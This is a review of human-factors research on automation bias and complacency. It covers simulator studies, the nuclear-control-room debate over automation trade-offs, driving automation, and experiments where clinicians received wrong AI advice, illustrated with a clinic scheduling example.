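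The experiment also shows why trust is a poor guide to behaviour. According to slides from the National Academies, the correlation between how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it is positive but often low.

### Advice replaces the search

Competing tasks explain why people look at the evidence less often. They don't fully explain why people would follow an automated instruction to press a button when a gauge on the same screen shows that they shouldn't.

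Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

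| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses when the aid was right (of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for people without it. They also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none. (Skitka's discussion also says that people with the aid responded correctly to 65 per cent of the unannounced events, but the average in the table implies 59 per cent. The two percentages may have got mixed up.)

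Any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even pressing the wrong button, so the scoring overstates how alert the unaided students were. But both groups were scored the same way, so the scoring can't explain the gap between them.

The aid still helped overall, because its users gained about eleven correct responses on the events it handled properly, more than they lost on the other twelve. If all the events mattered equally, an employer would be right to buy the aid based on the total alone. But the total doesn't show that people had largely stopped acting as a safeguard.

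Too much faith in the aid doesn't seem to be the reason, because its users followed it even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both.

People who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). This fits the idea that people had stopped searching because they saw it as the aid's job. But they answered the questions about responsibility after the task, and people who have made mistakes may be inclined to say that the job wasn't theirs.

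People who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer omission errors (correlation −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka's text mistakenly says the opposite, that those who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table are negative. The data can't show whether doubt led people to check the aid or whether they came to doubt it after checking and finding errors.

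### Looking without noticing

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several ways to stop people from skipping their checks. Some students worked in pairs, with a co-pilot to help monitor. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Some were told in training that they must verify each instruction, rather than that they could.

None of these measures significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed. The only thing that helped was training that explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Students who had it still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, and they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. (The co-pilots had a stack of multiplication problems to get through, so the pairs may not have had much spare attention.)

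Telling people to check automated output may do so little partly because they can look at information without taking it in, as some of the students in Berlin did. In the second experiment, 11 students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Only one of them knew that the readings contradicted it, and that student could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

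This makes it unlikely that many students weighed the evidence and decided that the aid was more likely to be right. It doesn't quite prove that they failed to take in the readings, because the researchers asked about the readings only after the students had decided. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis might misremember a reading to fit it. The first experiment makes that explanation less likely, because students who missed the error had spent less time on each gauge than those who caught it. Manzey and colleagues also point to a 2007 study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots in a simulator looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong.

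Checking the data does help people catch errors. In earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues with the same simulator, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, but only a minority of those who had checked everything did so. People have to open the data to catch most errors, but that isn't always enough. If the clinic required the receptionist to open Mr Adler's record before approving the schedule, she could still miss the note that he had called to confirm.

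### Is silence or wrong advice worse?

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared two ways a decision aid can fail. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials before, without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice. People were slower and somewhat less accurate without advice, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

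This makes sense if the two failures leave people with different tasks. People who get no advice have to make the diagnosis themselves, perhaps a little out of practice, while people who get wrong advice already have an answer and have to find a reason to doubt it.

Missing advice can be more harmful when people can't see that it is missing. A person who expects a diagnosis will probably notice if there isn't one, just as the receptionist would notice a blank schedule. But when the appointment tool fails to highlight Mrs Brandt, whose phone number no longer works, nothing on the screen looks incomplete. Skitka's aid failed in the same way, and its users missed two in five of the events it didn't flag.

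These results mostly concern early failures, when people still expect the machine to work. Once they know an aid is unreliable, they adapt to the kind of mistake it makes. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), participants flew a simulated drone with an alerting system that was either perfect or only 60 per cent reliable. When the system tended to miss problems, participants looked away from their ground surveillance task, presumably to watch for problems themselves. When it tended to raise false alarms, they were slower to look at the system after an alert.

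Human factors researchers call acting on an alert *compliance* and taking no action when there is no alert *reliance*. False alarms mainly erode compliance, and misses mainly erode reliance. The clinic therefore can't predict how the receptionist's behaviour will change from the number of mistakes alone. She will start to ignore the tool's highlights if it keeps highlighting people who turn up, and she will start to read the rest of the list if it keeps leaving out people who don't. Reading the rest of the list is useful but takes time from her other work.

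### When errors are rare

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) meta-analyzed earlier experiments and found that people check an aid less as it becomes more accurate. When a larger share of its alarms are right, people accept more of them without checking, and the same is true of its silences, when it raises no alarm. Checking seemed to fall more steeply for silences than for alarms, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

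As a result, each error that a good tool still makes may be more likely to get through. Suppose one appointment tool makes 100 errors in 1,000 bookings and the receptionist catches 80 of them. A better tool makes only 10 errors in the same number of bookings, but she has grown used to its being right and catches 3. She now misses 70% of the errors instead of 20%, yet only 7 reach patients instead of 20. Even if she caught none, only 10 would reach patients.

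So a fall in the detection rate is not by itself a reason to prefer a worse tool, but it becomes one if the rare errors are much more harmful than the common ones were. In this example, the better tool does more damage overall if each error that gets through is at least three times as harmful. That could happen if the developers had fixed all the easy cases and left the strange ones. The lower detection rate would also be a problem if the clinic had cut other safeguards because it assumed the receptionist was still catching 80 per cent of errors.

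When errors are rare, operators also lack the experience of failure that made the Berlin students more careful. If a tool fails only once a year, its operator may be no better prepared for later failures than for the first.

At the other extreme, an aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. Researchers usually put this threshold at a reliability of roughly 0.70 to 0.75, an estimate that goes back to a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts it at around 0.75, or a d′ of 1.35, and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below this point even when they would do better to ignore it. People depend less on an aid as it gets worse, but sometimes still too much.

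The threshold is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't transfer well to tasks where faults are rare. A reliability of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 only if the aid is equally good at recognising faulty and sound cases. In the clinic, where 2 per cent of cases are faulty, a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent reliable but would miss every fault. The threshold should also depend on how well the person does alone, since an aid that is 80 per cent accurate is of little use to someone who is 95 per cent accurate and has enough time to do the task unaided.

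### Isn't it rational to check less?

Checking takes time, and time spent checking a machine that is nearly always right is mostly wasted. On this view, much of what researchers call complacency is reasonable. Moray and Inagaki made this argument in 2000, and called an operator "eutactic" if they sample information as often as the situation requires. Before we can call an operator complacent, we have to work out how often they should check.

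A simple calculation gives a first answer. Let p be the chance that an output is faulty, d the chance that a check catches the fault, L the cost of a fault that gets through, and k the cost of a check. Leaving aside false alarms, a check is worthwhile if

p × d × L > k

Suppose the receptionist takes two minutes to check a booking, so k = 2. The other values below are invented, and L is also in minutes.

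| Booking | p | d | L | Expected saving, in minutes | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine eye test | 0.02 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.96 | No |
| Urgent blood test | 0.02 | 0.80 | 600 | 9.6 | Yes |
| Routine eye test after a bad software update | 0.10 | 0.80 | 60 | 4.8 | Yes |
| Urgent blood test, record opened but not taken in | 0.02 | 0.15 | 600 | 1.8 | No |

A receptionist who checks every blood test but no eye tests is not complacent, even if she opens very few records overall. She becomes complacent if she also stops checking the blood tests, or if she still ignores the eye tests after the update. In the last row, the check has become a formality. It still takes her two minutes, but it gives too little protection to justify the time, even for an urgent appointment.

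The calculation assumes that she knows p, which she can only learn by checking or by hearing about mistakes later. Suppose she opens one record in fifty for three months, or 60 out of 3,000. If 5 per cent of the bookings were faulty and she caught 80 per cent of the faults in the records she opened, she would still have about a one in twelve chance of finding nothing wrong. At 5 per cent, even the eye tests would be worth checking, since their break-even point is 2 ÷ (0.80 × 60), or about 4 per cent. Some checks are therefore worth doing even if they fall short of break-even on the day, because they show whether the tool has changed.

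The receptionist spends the two minutes on checking, but a missed blood test mostly harms the patient. The amount of checking that is rational for her can therefore be too little for the patients she books in.

To some extent, people reduce their checks in the way the formula recommends. In an experiment by Schuler, 125 people searched images for threats with an imperfect aid while doing a tracking task. As they gained experience, their behaviour moved towards a calculated optimum, although Schuler cautions that the optimum needs more testing. In related experiments, participants gave up some accuracy in spotting threats to spend more attention on tracking, which can be sensible if both tasks count.

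The Berlin students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. When they could verify a diagnosis with two gauges, they completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps. When they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1 per cent. Students with the aid that carried out repairs skipped the most steps in these difficult cases. The students seem to have been responding to the extra effort, but they had no reason to think that complicated faults were less important or that the aid was better at diagnosing them.

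Skipping checks is harder to defend as a sensible trade in Skitka's study, where the students seem to have gained nothing measurable from it. If they had neglected the gauges to save effort for other things, they should have done better at tracking or found the work easier than people who had no aid, but they did neither. The gauges were always accurate and in plain view, so a quick look would have exposed any of the wrong instructions.

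People can also give automation too little weight. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that provided a judgement and a level of certainty. The aid had a d′ of 3, which means it would be right about 93 per cent of the time if unbiased. People using it still performed poorly, close to what the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would predict, and they used the aid's judgements much less effectively than pairs of people use each other's.

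Checking the evidence would have settled the question in Skitka's simulation, but in the signal detection task the evidence was ambiguous and the aid's output deserved a lot of weight. The receptionist faces both kinds of question. She can find out whether Mr Adler has confirmed by reading one line of his record, and it would be careless not to. She is much less likely to know whether his risk score should have been 0.60 instead of 0.70, and if the tool's scores have been accurate so far, she would usually do better to accept the score.

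## Does the trade-off hold for expert operators and in newer studies?

Most participants in the experiments so far had used their machine for only a few hours. Nuclear operators and airline pilots have years of training, usually work in crews, and may notice at once that a reading makes no sense. The routine-failure trade-off could be weaker for them, or it could be stronger because they have more skill to lose.

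Jamieson and Skraaning identified four studies in the 2014 meta-analysis of 18 whose participants were not students. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, made no difference in two and worsened it in one. One study reported results for taking over by hand and three reported results for situation awareness, and none of these results showed a relation with the level of automation. They conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple laboratory tasks but has little support in complex work.

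The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because they include differences that were not statistically significant, and two of the experiments were very small. Calhoun and colleagues tested six people, and Cummings and Mitchell had three in each condition. In both experiments, performance tended to be worse with more automation (p = 0.16 and 0.07). Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers, who also tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = 0.14).

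The fourth experiment is Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots using the ice aid. It found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong descriptions. Of the expert results, this one fits the trade-off best, but Jamieson and Skraaning's table, which takes its scores from the meta-analysis, leaves this finding out.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of a nuclear power plant. Their data came from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway that was not designed to test the trade-off.

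Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, software that helps operators carry out written instructions step by step. Each crew worked at four degrees of automation, one of them manual, with a different version of the scenario each time.

The scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves pressure in the reactor. Over about 30 minutes, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed again. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to shut off the leak with a second valve, the block valve. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a steam leak, then triggered the relief system while the fault was still present. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve once more. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing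 coolant.

The table shows the main results. The F values come from the slides of a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The last column, recalculated from the F values, shows what share of the variation in each operator's scores the degree of automation explains.

| Measure | With more automation | F (3, 63) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time and task performance | No significant change | not given | not given |
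| Workload | No significant change | not given | not given |
| Situation awareness | Better | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Operators' rating of cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' rating of being out of the loop | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 |

The rise in situation awareness is the main result, because the trade-off predicts a fall. It is borderline on this test (p about 0.05). The slides give its size as 0.30, but that figure comes from a separate test for a steady rise across the four degrees of automation, which had a clearer result (p = 0.01). A weakness of all three questionnaire results is that the test seems to treat the 22 operators as independent, although members of the same crew had just been through the same events.

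### The reply from the meta-analysis team

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised five objections. ("DOA" is degree of automation, and three of the four people who wrote the reply had also written the 2014 meta-analysis.)

Their most basic objection is that the aid kept working when the plant failed. The trade-off concerns what happens when an aid disappears or gives wrong advice. If an aid helps people manage faults and keeps working, more of it may well help more. The objection is valid for the claim that people get worse at taking over by hand, since none of the crews lost an aid they had been relying on.

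But the aid did reach its limit when it sent a signal to reset the valves and one stayed open, which kept the software from going on to the next step. The crew then had to handle a situation that the software couldn't. Operators meet this sort of trouble all the time. In the clinic, the appointment tool might produce a good schedule on a day when the phone network is down and no texts reach patients. The tool hasn't malfunctioned, but the receptionist still has to notice the problem and do something about it. The experiment can't show how crews would do with an aid that carried on regardless, because the stop was itself a hint that something was wrong.

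Nor did the experiment measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning's article acknowledges. This matters more than it may seem to. If the more automated versions gave the crews no extra help on a normal day, there is little reason to expect them to cost anything on a bad one. (The researchers seem to have changed their minds about what they had measured. Two tables from 2018 list the crews' task performance as routine performance, while the later article treats it as failure performance.)

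An earlier experiment partly fills the gap. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2002 study in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance when the automation failed, situation awareness or workload. The study therefore found the trade-off's benefit for routine work without its expected costs. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators. They worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system, and the published statistics suggest that only about six people took part.

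At the end of each scenario, operators filled in a questionnaire rating how important eight plant parameters had been. The researchers measured situation awareness by scoring whether each rating agreed with the experts' view. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They are right, and the timing adds to the problem, because an operator who was confused for ten minutes may understand everything by the end. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve kept coming up throughout the scenario, so operators had to keep track of it, and that no measure of awareness has been properly validated for this kind of work. They also point out that the meta-analysis included indirect measures of awareness as well. That is a reason to trust its average less, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a better measure.

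The operators' own ratings fitted the trade-off and, as the table shows, showed the largest effects in the experiment. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too easily. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or what operators thought the experimenters wanted to hear. This objection is only partly right. Designers should take it seriously when experienced operators say they feel out of the loop, but the trade-off is about performance, and these operators handled the valve no worse.

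Finally, the study had only eight crews. With so few, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance only if the average difference is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences. That is a very large effect, so the study could easily have missed a real loss.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They conceded that statistical power may have been low, added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported a power of 0.94 for this larger analysis. This makes the objection much weaker, but power is calculated for an effect of a particular size, so a smaller loss remains possible.

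Another problem is that every version of the scenario contained a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. The Berlin students who had seen their aid fail once were much less likely to be misled by it afterwards. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews found the block valve and others never did, even though the fault kept returning.

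The kind of task may matter as much as who performs it. The students in Berlin who lost manual skill had trouble keeping the oxygen steady, which needs constant small corrections. The nuclear crews were following a procedure that doesn't advance until the operator acts, so they had less of that skill to lose. Laboratory and control-room studies differ in so many ways that expertise alone can't explain a different result.

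The nuclear experiment therefore weakens the case for stating the trade-off as a general law, but does not refute it. Wickens and colleagues themselves say that the trade-off's applicability to real work "remains an open issue". Anyone using it to design a control room still has to show that it applies there.

Gawron's 2019 list of automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents has 26 entries, and in about 15 of them the pilots had lost track of what was happening. These cases show that this can happen to experts too. But the list leaves out flights on which pilots caught the problem, and it doesn't compare more automated aircraft with less automated ones, so we can't use it to determine whether failures get worse as automation increases.

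### Ranking a real plant

The dispute assumes that someone can tell which of two plants is more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to do this with another Halden experiment, from 1998, in which two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from technical records by counting how often and for how long each automatic device had been active. In some versions, they also subtracted the operators' manual work.

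They could not reproduce the experts' ranking. They could get almost any ranking by changing which devices they included and whether they counted activations or minutes. A modern plant has automatic controllers, safety interlocks and programmed sequences running at once, and how much each one does depends on what is happening in the plant. The same problem arose on a much smaller scale in the clinic, with sorting and drafting.

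Some practitioners have come to a similar view. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had written fixed levels of automation into their policies. The airlines found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale from less to more automated. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. Researchers can still compare degrees of automation in two versions of one tool that differ in a single respect, but the airlines' experience is a good reason not to ask whether a whole control room or clinic is "too automated".

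In a 2009 experiment at Halden, researchers concluded that a very high degree of automation had not caused the loss of performance they expected. The automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stood by to help if something failed. The researchers had expected the operators to lose touch with the plant. They identified 17 probable cases of this in the performance data, simulator logs, videos and interviews, and reached their conclusion after plant experts had examined these cases. The study was exploratory and did not vary the degree of automation systematically, so it is suggestive at most.

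### What counts as an automation failure?

The disagreement about the valve grew into a wider one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have never properly settled this question, and that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to be useful. A definition that counts only breakdowns inside the machine leaves many real accidents outside the theory, while one that counts every bad outcome allows almost any result to be made to fit it.

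They propose three main kinds of failure. An *elementary* failure is the loss or malfunction of a single function, as when the appointment software won't start. A *systemic* failure arises from how a function depends on other things. For example, the clinic's tool might calculate its scores correctly, but from attendance records that another program has scrambled. In a *human-automation interaction breakdown*, the design hides or misrepresents what the machine is doing, as when the tool switches booking rules in holiday weeks without any notice.

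The crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009 shows why a narrow definition of automation failure is awkward. A faulty altimeter reading led the automatic throttle to cut engine power as if the aircraft were touching down. The throttle responded to that reading as designed, but the pilots would probably not have said the automation was working.

Fifteen commentaries followed in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Several writers agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez found that 88 per cent of the failures they classified in research on driving automation involved unexpected or hidden modes of operation. Only two studies had staged a systemic failure.

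The proposed categories overlap, since a program that gives unreliable advice could count as an elementary failure or as an interaction breakdown. More importantly, nobody has yet shown that operators respond differently to different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this and have begun simulator experiments on systemic failures.

For error detection, it may be more useful to ask whether a failure is obvious, like a blank screen, or hidden, like a full schedule built from scrambled records. All three categories can include both kinds, so knowing the cause of a failure doesn't tell us how likely the receptionist is to notice it.

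### When the highlighting fails too

A 2025 experiment at the University of Western Australia tested a failure that people had to notice for themselves. Its 192 participants had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in a simulated air traffic control task. A low-degree aid highlighted these conflicts, along with near misses, but left people to resolve the conflicts by hand. A high-degree aid resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and others had both.

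The automation failed only once, which is closer to working life than the usual experiment, where people see several failures in an hour and learn to expect more. The table compares how many participants missed the failure in the other groups with how many missed it in the group that had only the high-degree aid.

| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
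| High-degree aid only | That aid | Baseline |
| Both aids | High-degree aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both aids | Both | 15 points higher |
| Low-degree aid only | That aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it helped people catch the other aid's mistake 23.6 seconds faster than the baseline group, but they did worse than they would have without it when it also failed.

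The last row is the strongest evidence against the trade-off, because people did far worse when the less automated aid failed. The researchers suggest that participants relied too much on the highlighting to guide their search. If so, people with only the high-degree aid may have kept scanning the whole screen, while those with highlighting looked mainly at the marked aircraft. The receptionist is in the same position when the tool fails to highlight Mrs Brandt, because the tool determines which records she reads even though it automates very little of her job.

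This shows that an operator's chances of catching an error can depend more on what the machine draws attention to than on how much of the task it does. It doesn't show that less automation is generally worse when the automation fails, because the two aids failed in different ways and no one knows how much of the gap this explains.

The figures also give a rough idea of when it is worth adding a highlighter to a more automated tool. Suppose that the high-degree aid fails and that the highlighter fails with it in a share q of cases. The highlighter reduces the share of people who miss the failure if

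8 × (1 − q) > 15 × q

which means that q has to be below about 35 per cent. Two independent systems would probably meet this condition. The clinic's tool might not, because its highlights and its proposed schedule both come from the same records. If Mrs Brandt's entry wrongly shows a working phone number, the tool will neither highlight her name nor allow for her absence. A second check on the schedule is worth much more if it uses different information.

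### Drivers who look away

None of these experiments followed people for long. Studies of driving provide better long-term evidence, because some researchers have recorded drivers for weeks or months. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed in some conditions, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. The studies had 1,482 participants in total; 19 took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. The analysis averaged the effect sizes instead of ranking them, as the 2014 meta-analysis had done.

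Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly, though some individual studies found less workload, some found more, and many found no change. The overall result is a little surprising, since a driver who doesn't have to steer has less to do. Perhaps drivers fill the time with other activities, or perhaps supervising a car is itself tiring.

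Several of the studies suggest that drivers become less attentive as they get used to the automation:

- Naujoks and colleagues found no overall difference in side activities among 32 drivers, but those with experience of such systems did more of them when the automation was on.
- Reagan and colleagues recorded ten drivers for four weeks. Drivers handled their phones more with the automation on, but only in the later part of the study.
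- In Miller and Boyle's simulator study of 48 people, glances away from the road grew longer towards the end with automation but not in manual driving.

The two-hour Berlin laboratory study was too short to clearly show this gradual decline in checking, and the decline is not universal. Dunn and colleagues recorded two groups of drivers for at least a year. The smaller group, with 30 drivers, did more visual or manual side tasks when the automation was on, but the larger group, with 120, did not. In a simulator experiment by He and colleagues, drivers with automation even spent more time looking at cues to upcoming traffic events, which is how a designer would hope they would use the attention they no longer needed for steering.

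Vasta and Biondi also compared some automation with none, so their results can't show whether a more automated car would make drivers less attentive than a less automated one. They left out studies that dealt only with how drivers take back control, so the results show how often drivers stop watching, but not how often they miss a failure as a result.

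## How often do people catch wrong AI advice?

Estimates of how often people go wrong when AI advice is wrong range from 7 per cent to about 80 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count and whether they also tested people without advice. People make these errors even though their task seems easier than that of drivers and plant operators, who have to notice a failure while doing something else. People using AI advice have it in front of them and only have to accept or reject it.

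### Reviews of automation bias

In a 2012 review of 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human–computer interaction, Goddard and colleagues estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases without the software would make about 25 if its advice were wrong every time.

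*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 newer experiments with 19,774 participants and finds broad agreement that professional experience is the best protection against following wrong advice, although experts follow it too. In one of the experiments, Kücking and colleagues asked 210 nurses and doctors to assess wounds with an AI aid. Those with specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with the aid when it was wrong.

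Two other experiments in the review, by Selten and colleagues and by Bashkirova and Krpan, found no automation bias. Their results suggest that people instead show confirmation bias, following advice because it matches what they already think. This is only partly reassuring, since an operator who has made the same mistake as the machine has no reason to question its advice.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and gave them problems they knew nothing about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three other studies of experts working in their own field did find the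 bias, but it was much weaker. These counts are rough, because the survey's subgroups add up to ten studies, not nine. The survey suggests that many participants in earlier experiments followed wrong advice because they had no incentive to check it. That is plausible for online workers, but radiologists have also done badly at catching wrong advice.

### Doctors given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

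*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

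An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which McKnight's Senior Living reported, also measured how accurately clinicians made three diagnoses without AI. The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard AI model and a systematically biased one.

| Accuracy, per cent | Good or standard advice | Wrong or biased advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 | 19.8 | not measured |
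| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | not measured |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | not measured |
| Qazi: doctors' first-choice diagnosis | 90.5 | 76.1 (wrong in half the cases) | not measured |
| Jabbour: clinicians | 75.9 | 61.7 | 73.0 |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists in the first row may reflect help from good advice as well as harm from bad advice. The study can't separate the two because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI. If inexperienced radiologists get 60 per cent right alone, good advice added 20 points and bad advice took away 40, but if they get only 40 per cent right alone, good advice added 40 and bad advice took away 20.

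*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong on 12 of 40 images, and radiologists who worked with one for months would probably learn to distrust it.

*A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a meta-analysis presented as a conference poster, pooled five studies and reported an odds ratio of 4.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18). If radiologists were right 80 per cent of the time with good advice, this ratio would mean they were right about 45 per cent of the time with bad advice, with a range of 26 to 65 per cent across the interval. The poster includes the figures for Dratsch's inexperienced readers, so its average also mixes the benefit of good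 advice with the harm of bad advice.

The averages in the trial by Qazi and colleagues understate the effect of flawed recommendations, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, doctors with flawed recommendations got about 62 per cent of the flawed cases right, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group. Some of them never looked at the recommendations, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap could be due to these doctors missing out on the help that correct recommendations gave the other group.

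The Jabbour experiment gives the clearest evidence of harm: biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, while standard predictions raised it by only 2.9. At those rates, a hospital tool that gave most patients standard predictions and the rest biased ones would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about 20 per cent of patients received biased predictions.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a more recent study, in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI gave a false all-clear. The radiologists were less likely to look at the cancer, and looked at it more briefly when they did. They seem to have missed cancers because they searched less, whereas some of the Berlin students opened the right gauges but did not take in the readings.

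These medical tools all worked mainly at the analysis stage. They offered a rating, a prediction or a diagnosis, and the doctor decided what to do. So the studies show that wrong advice does harm, but they can't show whether a more automated tool would do more harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort. A tool that fills in the answer by default could have the same effect, because accepting the answer takes less work than changing it.

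### Why the rates differ so much

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When people had reached a correct answer and the AI wrongly disagreed, they kept their answer in 80 per cent of cases.

The table follows 100 typical cases, using the averages that Berger and colleagues report. This assumes that people who agree with the AI keep their answer. The result is approximate because the averages come from datasets with different designs.

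| Before the person sees the advice | Cases | Person right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 21 | 7 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13 | 10 |
| Person and AI both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

The AI is wrong in 23 of these cases, and the person ends up with the wrong answer in 13 of them, or about 55 per cent. In ten of the 13, the person had already made the same mistake, so the advice didn't change their mind. People switched from a correct answer to a wrong one because of the AI's advice in only about 3 per cent of all 100 cases. A researcher could therefore report a rate of 3, 20 or 55 per cent for the same behaviour.

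Published studies do differ in this way. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If the expert was right and the AI wrong in only 100 of them, the rate among those would be 38 per cent. (The AI's advice corrected a mistake only 29 times, so on this measure the experts did slightly worse for listening to it.)

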